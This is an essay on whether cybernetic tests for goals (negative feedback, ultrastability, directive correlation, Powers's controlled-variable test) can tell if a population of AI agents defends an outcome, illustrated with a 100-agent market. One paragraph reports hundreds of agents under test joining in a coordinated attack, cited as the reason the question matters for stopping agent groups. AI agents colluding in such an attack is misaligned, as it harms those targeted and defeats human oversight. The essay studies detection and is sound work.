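# Homeostasis, ultrastability and directive correlation as tests for goals in groups of AI agents

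## What the tests were meant to detect, and the question about groups

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s. Early on, it sought a definition of purpose that an observer could apply by watching what a system does, without asking what it intends. Three such tests, negative feedback, ultrastability and directive correlation, appeared between 1943 and 1950. Their inventors had animals and machines in mind. A population of AI agents, programs that each carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, is a less obvious subject. If some quantity in such a population, such as a price, holds steady for weeks, an observer may want to know whether the population is keeping it there or it has merely settled there.

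### Steady states in the body

The oldest idea behind the tests comes from physiology. In 1878, Claude Bernard classified living things by how much their surroundings govern them. The vital activity of plants and cold-blooded animals rises and falls with outside conditions, whereas that of birds and mammals stays steady through heat and cold. Bernard traced the difference to the blood and other fluids around the tissues, which he called the internal environment, and he held that a free and independent life depends on this environment staying fixed. He allowed for some variation. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, point out that he described the body's water as relatively constant and its oxygen as more or less so, and that he attributed the steadiness to continuous compensation for outside changes.

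Henderson and Haldane later revived the idea, according to the history *From Claude Bernard to Walter Cannon. Emergence of the concept of homeostasis* (2008), and the American physiologist Walter Cannon named it "homeostasis" in 1926 and defined it at length in 1929. He took the first half of the word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he was thinking of ranges. Human body temperature moves between 36.3°C and 37.3°C over a day. Blood sugar normally lies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre; above that range the body stores sugar in its tissues, and below it the liver releases some. Serious symptoms begin only when the level drops to about 45, and sugar spills into the kidneys only above 180. Cannon thus worked with an inner range, where compensation begins at the edges, and outer limits, beyond which the animal is in trouble.

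Cannon considered the word "equilibrium" but rejected it because chemists and physicists already used it for closed systems in which known forces balance. A cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature stays at that temperature without using energy, but a human body in the same room has to use energy to stay at 37°C, and it uses more when the room gets colder.

One principle Cannon set out in 1925 is that, because a body is open to countless disturbances, a steady state in it is itself evidence that something is keeping the balance or is ready to. This inference is fair for an animal because everybody knows what happens to a body when this balancing stops. Nobody knows this in advance for a group of agents, so a test is needed to show whether a steady group is being kept steady.

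According to Citizendium, an online encyclopaedia, Cannon used "homeostasis" for the steady states and spoke separately of the means of preserving them. Bechtel and Bich document that many later textbooks merged the two and equated homeostasis with one mechanism, negative feedback. Because the activity matters most for detecting goals, homeostasis here means keeping a variable within bounds by compensating activity, whatever the mechanism.

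### Purpose without a cause in the future

Engineers used feedback long before anyone had a theory of it. Bechtel and Bich identify the water clock of Ktesibios of Alexandria, from the second century BCE, as the first known case. Its float opened a valve when the water fell below a set level and closed it when the water reached that level. In James Watt's governor for the steam engine, spinning weights moved apart as the engine sped up, which reduced the flow of steam. In both devices, the present error, the gap between the actual state and the desired one, controls the correction.

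During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the two men extended this idea to animals and people.

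Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a bad name in science at the time. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that this was mainly because its definition implied a cause that comes later than its effect. If a torpedo turns because it is going to hit a ship, a hit that has not happened yet seems to cause the turn. Feedback removes the puzzle, because the torpedo is turned by a signal arriving from the ship now and by the difference between its present course and the ship's position. The paper therefore restricted "teleological" to behaviour controlled by such a difference. It also distinguished purpose from mere regularity. A clock is orderly and was built for a purpose, but its movement does not tend toward any final condition, so its performance does not count as purposeful.

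Their method matters as much as their definition because it is not limited to things with a nervous system or to things with a single body. They looked only at what an object does to its surroundings and what its surroundings do to it, and ignored its internal structure.

According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, and Gerd Sommerhoff, who wrote on the theory of biology, independently reached much the same set of concepts. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) places Sommerhoff and Rosenblueth and colleagues in one family of theories, which hold that a system has a goal if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome. Behaviour is plastic if the system reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances, meaning anything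 that would have prevented the outcome had the system not changed what it was doing.

The three tests differ in where the observer looks for these qualities. In a test for negative feedback, the observer checks whether the system's own error steers its behaviour. If something pushes the system away from its supposed goal, the response should oppose the push and shrink as the gap closes.

To test for ultrastability, an observer chooses a vital quantity, one that must stay within limits for the system to survive, and watches what happens when it goes outside those limits. An ultrastable system then keeps changing how it responds until the quantity is back within them.

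In a test for directive correlation, the observer asks whether, in a different environment, the response would have changed in the way needed to reach the same result. A falcon passes if it would have turned left after a mouse that ran left and right after a mouse that ran right, and would have missed the mouse if it had turned the opposite way.

All of this depends on claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Tugby explains why a record of past successes cannot replace those claims. A cat crouching at a mousehole has a goal even if no mouse ever comes out, and its posture alone does not show whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. To tell which, we need to know what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby doubts that anyone can turn this into a definition of goals that is neither empty nor open to counterexamples, which is a reason to treat the tests as evidence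 about goals rather than as a definition of them.

### Why a population is a hard case

The idea of extending homeostasis from bodies to groups is almost as old as the word itself. Cannon thought that the body's ways of keeping steady might be "suggestive for other kinds of organization" (quoted in Citizendium), and his *Relations of biological and social homeostasis* (1932) compared bodies with societies. Applying the idea to groups raises difficulties that do not arise with a falcon or a thermostat.

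The method of Rosenblueth and colleagues starts with an object that the observer has separated from its surroundings. An animal's skin largely settles where that boundary lies, but with a group of agents the observer has to decide who belongs. In a market, the system might be the sellers alone, with the buyers as its environment, or it might include the sellers, the buyers and the software that matches them. There is also no obvious place to look for a group's goal, whereas a thermostat has a dial that somebody can turn. The same may be true of animals. Bechtel and Bich report that some physiologists have given up looking for a temperature dial in the brain. One of them, Romanovsky, says that "a federation of independent thermoeffector loops" controls body temperature, with each loop acting on it separately, and he prefers to speak of a balance point. If he is right, the absence of a central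 controller does not prove that a system has no goal, because the same reasoning would imply that a warm-blooded body has none.

The members of a population also have aims of their own, in a sense that a body's cells do not. Each of a hundred trading programs may use its error to steer toward a goal and pass every test, but it does not follow that the hundred together have a goal. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener reported the belief, strong in the United States, that free competition "is itself a homeostatic process", and rejected it. The Greek blog post *Norbert Wiener κι ελεύθερη αγορά* (2010), which reprints the passage, concludes that each firm is a homeostatic system and the free market is not. Wiener's evidence was the succession of booms and slumps, together with wars and revolutions, which counts against the claim that such societies are steady. It does not address a market whose price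 does hold still, where we would still need to ask who or what is holding it.

Stable results can arise without anyone aiming at them. This idea is central to the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of markets, in which decentralised decisions produce order. Lewis (2016) argues that Hayek developed this account before he took up cybernetics, and that he later used negative feedback to make a different point, that markets must systematically disappoint people's expectations. On this view, feedback occurs throughout a market, because sellers change plans that fail, but the resulting price need not be anyone's goal. Finding corrections inside a group is therefore not enough to show that the group has a goal.

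Comparing a group with an uncontrolled case is harder too. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, defined a self-regulated process as one in which active compensation keeps the output relatively steady. He measured the efficiency of regulation by comparing how much a disturbance affects the output with and without the controller. A physiologist can sometimes remove the controller by cutting a nerve or taking out a gland. In a population the members do the controlling, if anything does, and without them there is no output to measure. Testing may also disturb the population. Wiener remarked that an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset it. Experimenters with AI agents have an advantage because they can often restart a population from the same point and change one thing, though agents that notice the experiment may still react to it.

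The question is practical as well as philosophical. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test joined in a single attack, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written that August by one of METR's investigators, summarises METR's account. Anyone who has to stop a group of agents from producing a result needs to know whether removing one of its causes will be enough, or whether the group will find another way to the same result.

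### Defended and by-product outcomes

The outcome variable is the measured quantity that an observer suspects the population is holding steady, and the bounds are the range within which it counts as steady. A defended outcome is one that the population acts to keep within bounds even when the conditions that would otherwise determine it change. A by-product outcome settles at a stable value because of what the members do for other reasons.

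Physiologists already speak of "defended" levels in this sense, and in their usage a defended level need not be constant. In a fever, a mammal's body raises the temperature it defends, so a feverish person shivers and reaches for blankets at a temperature that would ordinarily be too warm. During hibernation the defended temperature drops, but the animal keeps regulating it. Some researchers on body weight have dropped the idea of a set point, a target value with which the body compares its weight, and speak instead of a settling point, at which weight can stay steady without being defended.

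To tell the two kinds of outcome apart, an observer has to disturb the population or wait until something else does, and the kind of disturbance matters a great deal. A state disturbance pushes the outcome variable itself and leaves all standing conditions as they were. A parameter disturbance is a lasting change in one of the conditions that help determine where the outcome settles.

A lake that drains over a rocky sill recovers from a state disturbance, such as somebody emptying a few tankers of water into it, because the level rises and more water runs over the sill until the level comes back. After a parameter disturbance, such as a new stream that feeds the lake permanently, the level settles somewhat higher and stays there. The lake has no mechanism for keeping its level constant, although someone who tried only the tankers might think it did. For human body temperature, a hot bath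 is a state disturbance and a move to a colder country is a parameter disturbance, and within wide limits the temperature stays nearly constant through both.

### A market of 100 agents

One small market can serve as a test case throughout. A hundred AI agents sell computing time by the unit, each on behalf of a different owner. At a price of p per unit, the buyers together want 550 − p units, so they buy less as the price goes up. Each agent offers 0.5 + 0.09p units, so it sells more as the price goes up, and the hundred together offer 50 + 9p. The price settles where the two amounts agree:

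550 − p = 50 + 9p, which gives p = 50.

At that price the buyers take 500 units and each agent sells 5. At a price of 60 the agents would offer 590 units and the buyers would want 490, so 100 units would go unsold and sellers would have a reason to accept less. At 40 the agents would offer 410 units and the buyers would want 510, so buyers who couldn't get enough would have a reason to pay more.

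Here the outcome variable is the price. If an outsider forced it up to 60 for an hour and then stopped intervening, that would be a state disturbance. If buyers began to want more computing time at every price, or if the agents' owners had to pay more for electricity, that would be a parameter disturbance.

Suppose an observer has watched the price stay at 50 for several months and wants to know whether this population defends that price. One explanation is that each agent offers computing time according to what it costs its owner to run the machines, and 50 is the price at which a hundred such offers happen to meet demand. Another is that the agents have come, by agreement or by habit, to adjust their offers so that the price stays at 50, and would adjust them differently if costs or demand changed. As long as costs and demand stay the same, the offers, sales and price would be the same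 under either explanation.

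## Fixing the outcome, its bounds and the disturbances before testing

Before disturbing a population, the observer has to write down the outcome variable, its bounds, which agents belong to the population, how long to wait, and which disturbances to apply. An observer who chooses these after seeing the results can get almost any verdict, because the tests don't limit what can count as a goal.

### Any stable state can pass for a goal

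Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admitted that the vagueness of this left their definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because they thought voluntary action shows that purposes are real. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring the water to their mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles contract or in what order. This is a fair defence for people, who know what they have decided to do, but with a market the observer has to supply the interpretation.

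Later theorists defined the behaviour more exactly but left the goal just as open. Wallenmaier points out that neither Sommerhoff nor the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who in 1961 built on Sommerhoff's work, restricted what a goal state could be. He illustrates Nagel's account with a system of three variables, each with a value of 1, 2 or 3, whose goal is any state in which all three are equal. The system moves from 1, 2, 1 to 1, 1, 1. A disturbance then puts it at 3, 1, 2, and it moves to 2, 2, 2. Both moves count as reaching the goal, although they end in different states.

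An observer could do the same with the market by declaring that the agents' goal is the price at which offers match demand. If that price is 50 now and rising demand moves it to 52, the agents have reached their goal again, because offers match demand at 52. As long as the market settles somewhere, no change in demand or costs can count against this claim. The same reasoning would give a lake the goal of reaching the level at which as much water runs out as comes in.

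Ashby's test looks stricter when applied to an animal, because it covers only vital quantities and physiology determines which those are. In the market, the observer again has to choose the quantities, because a price of 60 for computing time isn't fatal to anyone.

Defining "obstacle" too broadly has a similar effect. Any claim about a goal has to allow for circumstances that would defeat it, since a cat trying to catch a mouse can still fail. Tugby warns that if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the claim means only that the outcome will occur unless something stops it. For the market, it would mean that the agents keep the price at 50 except when something moves it. An observer can avoid this by listing, before testing, the disturbances that the group should withstand if it has the goal.

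### How the observer's choices change the verdict

Suppose the buyers' demand changes by 20 units in either direction, so that they want 530 − p or 570 − p units instead of 550 − p. The agents go on offering 50 + 9p. The market then settles as follows:

| Change in demand | Price | Units sold | Sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 48 | 482 | 23,136 |
| 0 | 50 | 500 | 25,000 |
| +20 | 52 | 518 | 26,936 |

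If the bounds are 48 and 52, the price is steady in all three cases, but if they are 49 and 51, it is out of bounds in two of the three. The results differ only because the observer changed the bounds, since the agents' actions are the same.

The choice of variable matters too. The price moved by 4 per cent, units sold by 3.6 per cent and revenue by more than 7 per cent. An observer who chose the steadiest quantity after the test would pick units sold, and might report that the agents are defending sales of 500. One quantity will always vary least, so finding it is not evidence of a goal.

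Narrow bounds are easier to pass when the disturbances are small. In this market, every 10 units of extra demand raise the price by 1, so a price that fails the narrower bounds when demand changes by 20 passes them when demand changes by 10. It would pass any bounds if the changes were small enough. Wallenmaier complained that, on Sommerhoff's and Nagel's definitions, a system that copes with two values of a disturbance counts the same as one that copes with 25. Nagel required only that there be more than one value, although he suggested using the range of disturbances to measure how strongly a system is organised towards its goal. A verdict should therefore state both the bounds and the disturbances, for example "within 2 of 50, for changes in demand of up to 20 units".

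The bounds should come from something other than the price record. Cannon could point to the blood sugar level at which the kidneys begin to lose sugar. In a market, the bounds might be the price below which the owners lose money and the price above which buyers go elsewhere. If there are no such limits, the observer can at least make the bounds narrow enough that the planned disturbances would push the price outside them if the agents didn't defend it.

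The observer needs to fix the population because it determines what counts as a disturbance. If the population is the hundred sellers, a change in what buyers want comes from outside, and the sellers' offers are a response to it. If it includes the buyers, the same change is part of the population's own behaviour, and the observer has to find something else to disturb. The time span matters because a price that somebody has pushed up takes time to come back. It may still be out of bounds after ten minutes but well within them after a week. After a year, the owners may have bought more machines, and the observer would no longer be testing the same market.

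### Narrower and wider versions of the same goal

Fixing the variable and the bounds does not settle what the goal is, because behaviour that fits one goal also fits more specific and more general versions of it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) call this problem granularity in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They mainly criticise a measure from MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which scores behaviour by how well one can predict it by assuming it is the best way to achieve a given goal. The standard example is a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze.

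Rajcic and Søgaard ask what a mouse wants when it runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, only one of the ingredients, or just to stop being hungry. It might also go for the cheese even if it could only eat it later. The run is consistent with all of these. More generally, they ask how an observer could tell a system that aims at a state with certain features from one that aims at a state with those features and one more. For example, if a tennis player wins quickly, we can't tell from the result whether the player aimed to win or to win within a certain time.

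Similarly, a market price that stays at 50 for a month is consistent with the goal of keeping it at 50, keeping it at 50 only while electricity costs what it does now, keeping it between 40 and 60, or keeping it above the owners' costs.

In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases, behaviour is no evidence of a goal because it makes no difference to the result. If the maze has no cheese in it, a mouse that is looking for cheese scores the same as one wandering at random. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every route reaches it equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure may already deal with the simplest cases, such as a stone that cannot move, because a system scores nothing for goals it cannot affect. They think the black hole is harder, because whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how the observer describes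 the situation.

They add a difficulty that applies to groups. When two mice watch each other, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. They are still willing to treat such measures as useful tools if researchers are open about their assumptions.

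In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a record of actions comes from pursuing one of a large set of possible goals. The observer still has to decide which goals belong in the set and how much weight each gets.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a record of behaviour will not single out one goal from a family of similar ones. Their point about the two mice matters less here because it concerns models of how each agent reasons about the others. The cybernetic tests need no such model, since they treat the actions of the whole population as one joint response. Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to put agents in a simulation, vary the constraints and see which patterns of behaviour persist. This is also close to a disturbance test, though they would be slower to call the result a goal.

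### What disturbances can rule out

An observer may be able to rule out some goals for a group without being able to prove exactly which goal it has. Amin and Singh (2016) showed this for single agents in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In any fixed environment, infinitely many sets of rewards can explain the same behaviour.

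In their example, an agent on a grid with walls always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations fit this behaviour. The experimenter then moves the walls. In one new layout, the agent's behaviour shows that y is rewarding too, which rules out the first explanation. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some idea of how much more it values x.

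An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can find the most rewarding square quickly. Each experiment can give the agent a choice between the squares in many pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates, so seven experiments are enough for 100 squares. Amin and Singh consider that much freedom unrealistic, and they also give a method for an experimenter with a limited set of environments. At each step, the experimenter picks the environment that would eliminate the most candidates if the agent gave the least informative response possible.

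Amin and Singh make two assumptions that may not hold for a group. They assume that the agent behaves optimally, which a group of a hundred traders may not do. They also exclude an agent that is indifferent to everything, reasonably arguing that people who study an agent usually believe that it wants something. But when a market is steady, the question is whether the group wants anything. No number of experiments can rule out indifference, because every action is equally good to an indifferent agent, so its behaviour could match any goal by chance. Their method therefore helps an observer choose between goals, but the observer must add an explanation without a group goal and work out what it predicts.

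The experiments are necessary because the past record may not cover the new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the result. The paper constructs two models of the world that the system might be using, both consistent with everything observed. If the patients also took a drug that fixed their blood pressure, the system would choose one treatment under the first model and the other under the second. In other cases, an observer can prove in advance that a system will not choose a certain option, provided that the system understands the effects of its choices in the setting where it learned and picks what it believes is best. The proof is more likely to succeed if the new condition was already common in the observations. If a market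 has never had a big change in demand or costs, past observations give little basis for such a proof.

This answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection. The observer chooses which goals to test, but once the question is whether these hundred agents keep the price within 2 of 50 when demand rises by 50 units, the answer does not depend on the observer.

### Choosing disturbances that separate the explanations

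Psychologists who work on perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as a way of keeping perceptions at preferred values, use a procedure called the Test for the Controlled Variable. As *To Mix or Not To Mix* describes it, the researcher proposes a variable that a person may be controlling, disturbs it repeatedly, and watches whether the person cancels the effects. If the person does not, the researcher drops the hypothesis and forms a new one. The new hypothesis needs a new disturbance, because the old result cannot support a hypothesis made to fit it.

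Observing that an agent cancels a disturbance is not always enough to identify the variable it controls. In *Just Following Instructions*, an online demonstration of the procedure, a person adjusts a disk on a screen next to another disk. While the second disk stays the same, the person seems to be controlling the size of the first. Varying the second disk shows that the person has been controlling the relationship between the two. Disturbing only the first disk could not have revealed this, because both hypotheses predict the same response. Similarly, in an example that Tugby takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat waiting at a mousehole would also go for a bowl of cream, so chasing a mouse would not prove that it had been waiting for one.

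The disturbances should be ones for which "the agents defend X" and "X is a by-product of Y" predict different results. If the bounds are 48 and 52, an increase in demand of 20 units doesn't meet this requirement. Agents who defend the price would keep it within the bounds, but so would agents who merely offer what their costs justify, since the price would settle at 52. An increase of 50 units does meet it, because without any defence 600 − p = 50 + 9p, so the price would rise to 55, outside the bounds. A rise in the agents' costs would also separate the explanations, as a later section shows.

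A disturbance also has to reach the outcome variable. The contents of a thermos flask stay hot because the flask blocks the flow of heat, which Wallenmaier calls pseudo-self-regulation. Similarly, if all the buyers had signed year-long contracts at a price of 50, the price would stay at 50 however much more computing time they wanted, without any agent acting to keep it there.

The population must also be able to respond. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea, Bellot and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's performance on a chosen task with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, so a model that does its best with limited skills can still score highly. A test of the market must also allow for what the agents are able to do. If each agent's machines could supply no more than 5.2 units, all hundred agents together could sell at most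 520. If demand then rose by 50 units, supply and demand would balance only at a price of 80. The price might then leave its bounds because the agents had too few machines, whatever they were trying to do.

For the market, the plan could be as short as this:

1. **Candidate goals:** the hundred sellers keep the price between 48 and 52, or they keep total sales between 490 and 510 units.
2. **Rival explanation:** each agent offers computing time according to its own costs, and the price is a by-product of those offers.
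3. **Disturbance:** buyers want 50 more units at every price for a month, and the observer records the average price and sales in the last week.
4. **Predicted results:**

| Explanation | Price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| The agents defend the price | 48 to 52 | 548 to 552 |
| The agents defend total sales | 90 to 110 | 490 to 510 |
| The price is a by-product | 55 | 545 |

A price of 70 would count against all three explanations. A price of 50 would rule out the last two but would not show whether the agents would also hold the price at 50 if their electricity became more expensive.

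## Testing for negative feedback

To test for negative feedback, the observer asks whether the gap between the actual price and some goal price causes the agents' offers to change. Rosenblueth and colleagues reached this question by dividing behaviour into classes one step at a time, and an observer who applies their scheme to a population can make a mistake at every step.

### The classification of 1943

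They define behaviour broadly, as any change in an object relative to its surroundings that an outside observer can detect. If the object is the group of a hundred sellers, its output (its effect on its surroundings) is their offers, and its input (what affects it from outside) includes the orders they receive and the prices they see.

The next step separates active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its own reaction. It may have taken in that energy earlier, as an animal does by eating, but the present input must not directly power the response. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it steers using energy that stays in the moving air. The sellers are active because their programs run on electricity that the owners pay for, and a rise in demand supplies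 none of it.

Only active behaviour can be purposeful, meaning that it can be interpreted as directed to a goal. Other active behaviour is purposeless, or random. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Some machines are not purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed to behave randomly, and a clock does not move towards a final condition. People can fire a gun at a target or at random, so hitting a target is not part of how a gun works. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. This definition is hard to apply to the sellers, because a price has no position in space and it is unclear which other object it should be correlated with. The observer has to read "correlation" loosely enough to include a match between a price and a number.

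Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, by which they meant negative feedback. In positive feedback, which occurs in some amplifiers, part of the output returns to the input and adds to it. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but uses no feedback, because it is too fast for a nerve impulse to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to correct it.

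In the last step of their classification, Rosenblueth and colleagues divide feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba only follows the source that attracts it. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which they call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

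Prediction can hide feedback. Suppose the sellers learn on Monday that buyers will want 20 more units starting Friday, and they have almost 20 more on offer by then. The price hardly moves, so an observer sees a large response and almost no error that could have caused it. A test that uses disturbances the agents can foresee would therefore miss feedback in the groups that are best at anticipating them.

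Rosenblueth and colleagues thought other divisions were possible. They said each of theirs picked out a single interesting feature and left everything else in an "amorphous remainder". They chose theirs partly because the same scheme covers machines and animals, however complicated their behaviour, which is also the reason for trying it on a market.

### Goals pursued without feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, but it also says that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." If that is right, the class should be empty. The paper's reason for this claim suggests a way to reconcile the two. A system that is to reach a goal needs signals from the goal "at some time". In the paper's example, the snake sees the frog before it strikes, so the frog's position guides the launch, though not the rest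 of the movement.

Their other example is harder to defend. Someone can set a machine to hit a shining object even though the machine cannot detect light. The signal from the object reached the person who aimed the machine, not the machine itself, and the purpose seems to belong to that person. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, sees a general weakness of the cybernetic account here, because a goal has to originate in some agent to whom we can ascribe it and the account does not identify one.

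A group can also have a goal without using feedback to reach it. Suppose the hundred sellers work out in January that selling 5 units each will keep the price at 50. They agree to sell exactly that amount all year and ignore the price from then on. If demand rises by 20 units, they still sell 500, and the price rises to 70, where 570 − p equals 500. A test for negative feedback would correctly find none, but it would be wrong to conclude that the sellers never had a goal.

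A failed test is weak evidence against a goal if the agents could have settled their actions in advance. It is better evidence about what the group will do next. A group that does not correct its course will not counteract a change in conditions, and that may matter more than its original goal to someone who wants to stop it.

### Gain

An observer measures how strongly a population opposes a disturbance by comparing the deviation that remains with the deviation d that would have occurred if the agents had not responded. In the market, if the agents kept offering 500 units and demand rose by 20, the price would rise by 20, as it did for the sellers who had stopped looking, so d = 20.

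The agents in the original market do respond. Let e be the deviation that remains, meaning the difference between the new price and 50. Each agent offers 0.09 more units for every 1 that the price goes up, so the hundred together offer 9 more, and each extra unit on sale brings the price down by 1. Their response therefore takes 9e off the price. If a population's response removes K for every 1 of remaining deviation, then

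e = d − Ke

e(1 + K) = d

e = d/(1 + K).

Here the gain K is 100 × 0.09 = 9, so a push of 20 leaves a deviation of 20/(1 + 9) = 2, and the price settles at 52. The agents' offers cancel the other 18.

The gain depends on the buyers as well as the agents. If the buyers were more sensitive to price, so that an extra unit on sale lowered the price by only 0.5, K would be 4.5 with the same agents. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, defined the loop gain as the change in a system's output per unit change in its input, multiplied by the change in input per unit change in output. He derived the formula without assuming that either relationship is linear, or that the system has a goal or even any feedback.

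He then classified systems by their gain. If K is zero, the disturbance has its full effect. If K is positive, the response opposes the disturbance, and the larger K is, the smaller the deviation. (Powers writes the gain with the opposite sign, so his negative-feedback systems have a negative gain.) If K is negative, the response adds to the disturbance. Suppose the sellers take a rising price as a sign that it will rise further and hold back units to sell later, so together they offer half a unit less for every 1 the price rises. Then K = −0.5, and the same push of 20 moves the price by 40, to 90. As K falls towards −1, the deviation grows without limit. Below −1, the price keeps moving further from where it started, and the formula no longer applies.

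The formula gives the price at which the market settles, if it settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already described how feedback can keep a system from settling. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, overcorrect, and swing more widely each time until it misses the light. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water towards the mouth.

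The market could do the same. Suppose each agent decides tomorrow's offer by looking at today's price. When demand rises by 20, the price jumps to 70 because the agents are still offering 500 units. At that price they would like to offer 680, but if they all do so the next day, they will have 110 more units than buyers would take for free. If instead they move only a tenth of the way from 500 to 680, they offer 518, the price is 52, and they have no reason to change again. If they move a fifth of the way each day, the price alternates between 70 and 34 forever. Powers worked out that, in general, the best fraction is 1/(1 + K), and that a system that moves by twice that fraction at each step never settles.

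Two populations can have the same gain even though one is steady and the other swings. This matters for software agents, which may all react to the same price within a second. A wildly swinging price does not show that nobody is trying to hold it steady.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Powers made his measurements on people, who used a lever to try to keep a short bar of light level with the centre of a screen. A computer kept adding a slowly changing random number to the bar's position. The subjects could detect this number only through its effect on the bar. Powers had first used a regular wave as the disturbance, until a critic suggested that the subjects were memorising it. He then switched to random numbers from a routine that repeats only after 37,000 hours, which also deals with the problem of agents who can predict a disturbance.

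Practised subjects kept the bar within about 2 per cent of full scale. The lever's position was almost a mirror image of the hidden disturbance, with a correlation that normally exceeded 0.99, but its correlation with the bar was usually below 0.1. Someone looking for the cause of the lever's movements in the bar, which was all the subject could see, would have found almost no relationship, because the subject was keeping the bar nearly constant. Powers estimated the gain at 30 or more, so no more than about 3 per cent of each disturbance reached the bar.

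In a later experiment, the screen showed four bars, each with its own random disturbance, and the lever moved all of them at once. The subject chose one and held it still. To find out which one, Powers calculated how much each bar would have varied if the lever's movements had been unrelated to the disturbances. Since the variances of unrelated quantities add, the expected variance, V_exp, is the variance due to the disturbance plus the variance due to the lever. He compared this with the variance he observed, V_obs. Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, a collection that reprints the paper, gives a stability factor:

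S = 1 − √(V_exp/V_obs).

If S is zero, the person is not controlling the bar. A positive S means the person's actions make the bar less stable, and a negative S means they make it more stable. For the bar the person was holding, S was typically between −4 and −9. For the other bars, S ranged between −1 and +1 in short runs and came close to 0 in ten-minute runs.

The same calculation works for the market. Suppose demand takes five different values over five weeks and the price has time to settle each week.

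| Change in demand | Change in price if offers stayed at 500 | Change in price due to the agents' offers | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −20 | +18 | 48 |
| −10 | −10 | +9 | 49 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| +10 | +10 | −9 | 51 |
| +20 | +20 | −18 | 52 |

The second column has a variance of 200 and the third a variance of 162. If the two were uncorrelated, the price would have a variance of 362, or 1.81 times that of the disturbance. The actual prices have a variance of 2, or 0.01 times that of the disturbance. The expected variance is 181 times the actual variance, so S = 1 − √181, or about −12.5.

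The market thus scores better than people who were deliberately holding a bar still, partly because people's hands lag and shake, while the theoretical market has no delay or noise. In Powers's laboratory this score would be overwhelming evidence of control, but here it comes from a hundred agents, none of which needs to care what the price is.

*Nature of Control*, an online version of the tracking task, defines the expected variation differently, as the amount the variable would have varied if the person had done nothing. For the market this gives a ratio of 100 instead of 181, and since 100 is (1 + K)², the observer can calculate the gain of 9 directly from it. Powers's 1978 version suits a population better in one respect, because nobody has to know what the market would be like if the agents did nothing. The observer needs a record of the disturbances, a record of the offers, and an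 estimate of how much one more unit on sale changes the price. However, adding the two variances assumes that offers and disturbances would be independent without control, a condition that comes up again in the test for directive correlation.

The record also has to be long. Powers found that in short runs the lever could have a correlation as high as 0.8 with a bar nobody was controlling. A few weeks of market data could mislead an observer in the same way.

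The observer should also keep testing after one variable passes. When Powers asked subjects to hold constant some other aspect of the four bars, they could keep two bars level with each other while both moved, or keep three in a straight line. He counted 16 such possibilities, but a subject could control only one at a time because the lever moves in only one way. A hundred sellers have a hundred offers to adjust, so in principle they could hold both the total supply and each seller's share of it steady at once. A test of the price alone would reveal neither.

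Powers added a check that the system can sense the variable it seems to control. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the other bars made no difference. An experimenter could similarly hide the price from the sellers, whose offers would then stop responding to it, and K would fall to zero. This would confirm that the response depends on the agents seeing the price, but the result would be the same whether each agent was protecting the price or merely using it to decide how much to sell.

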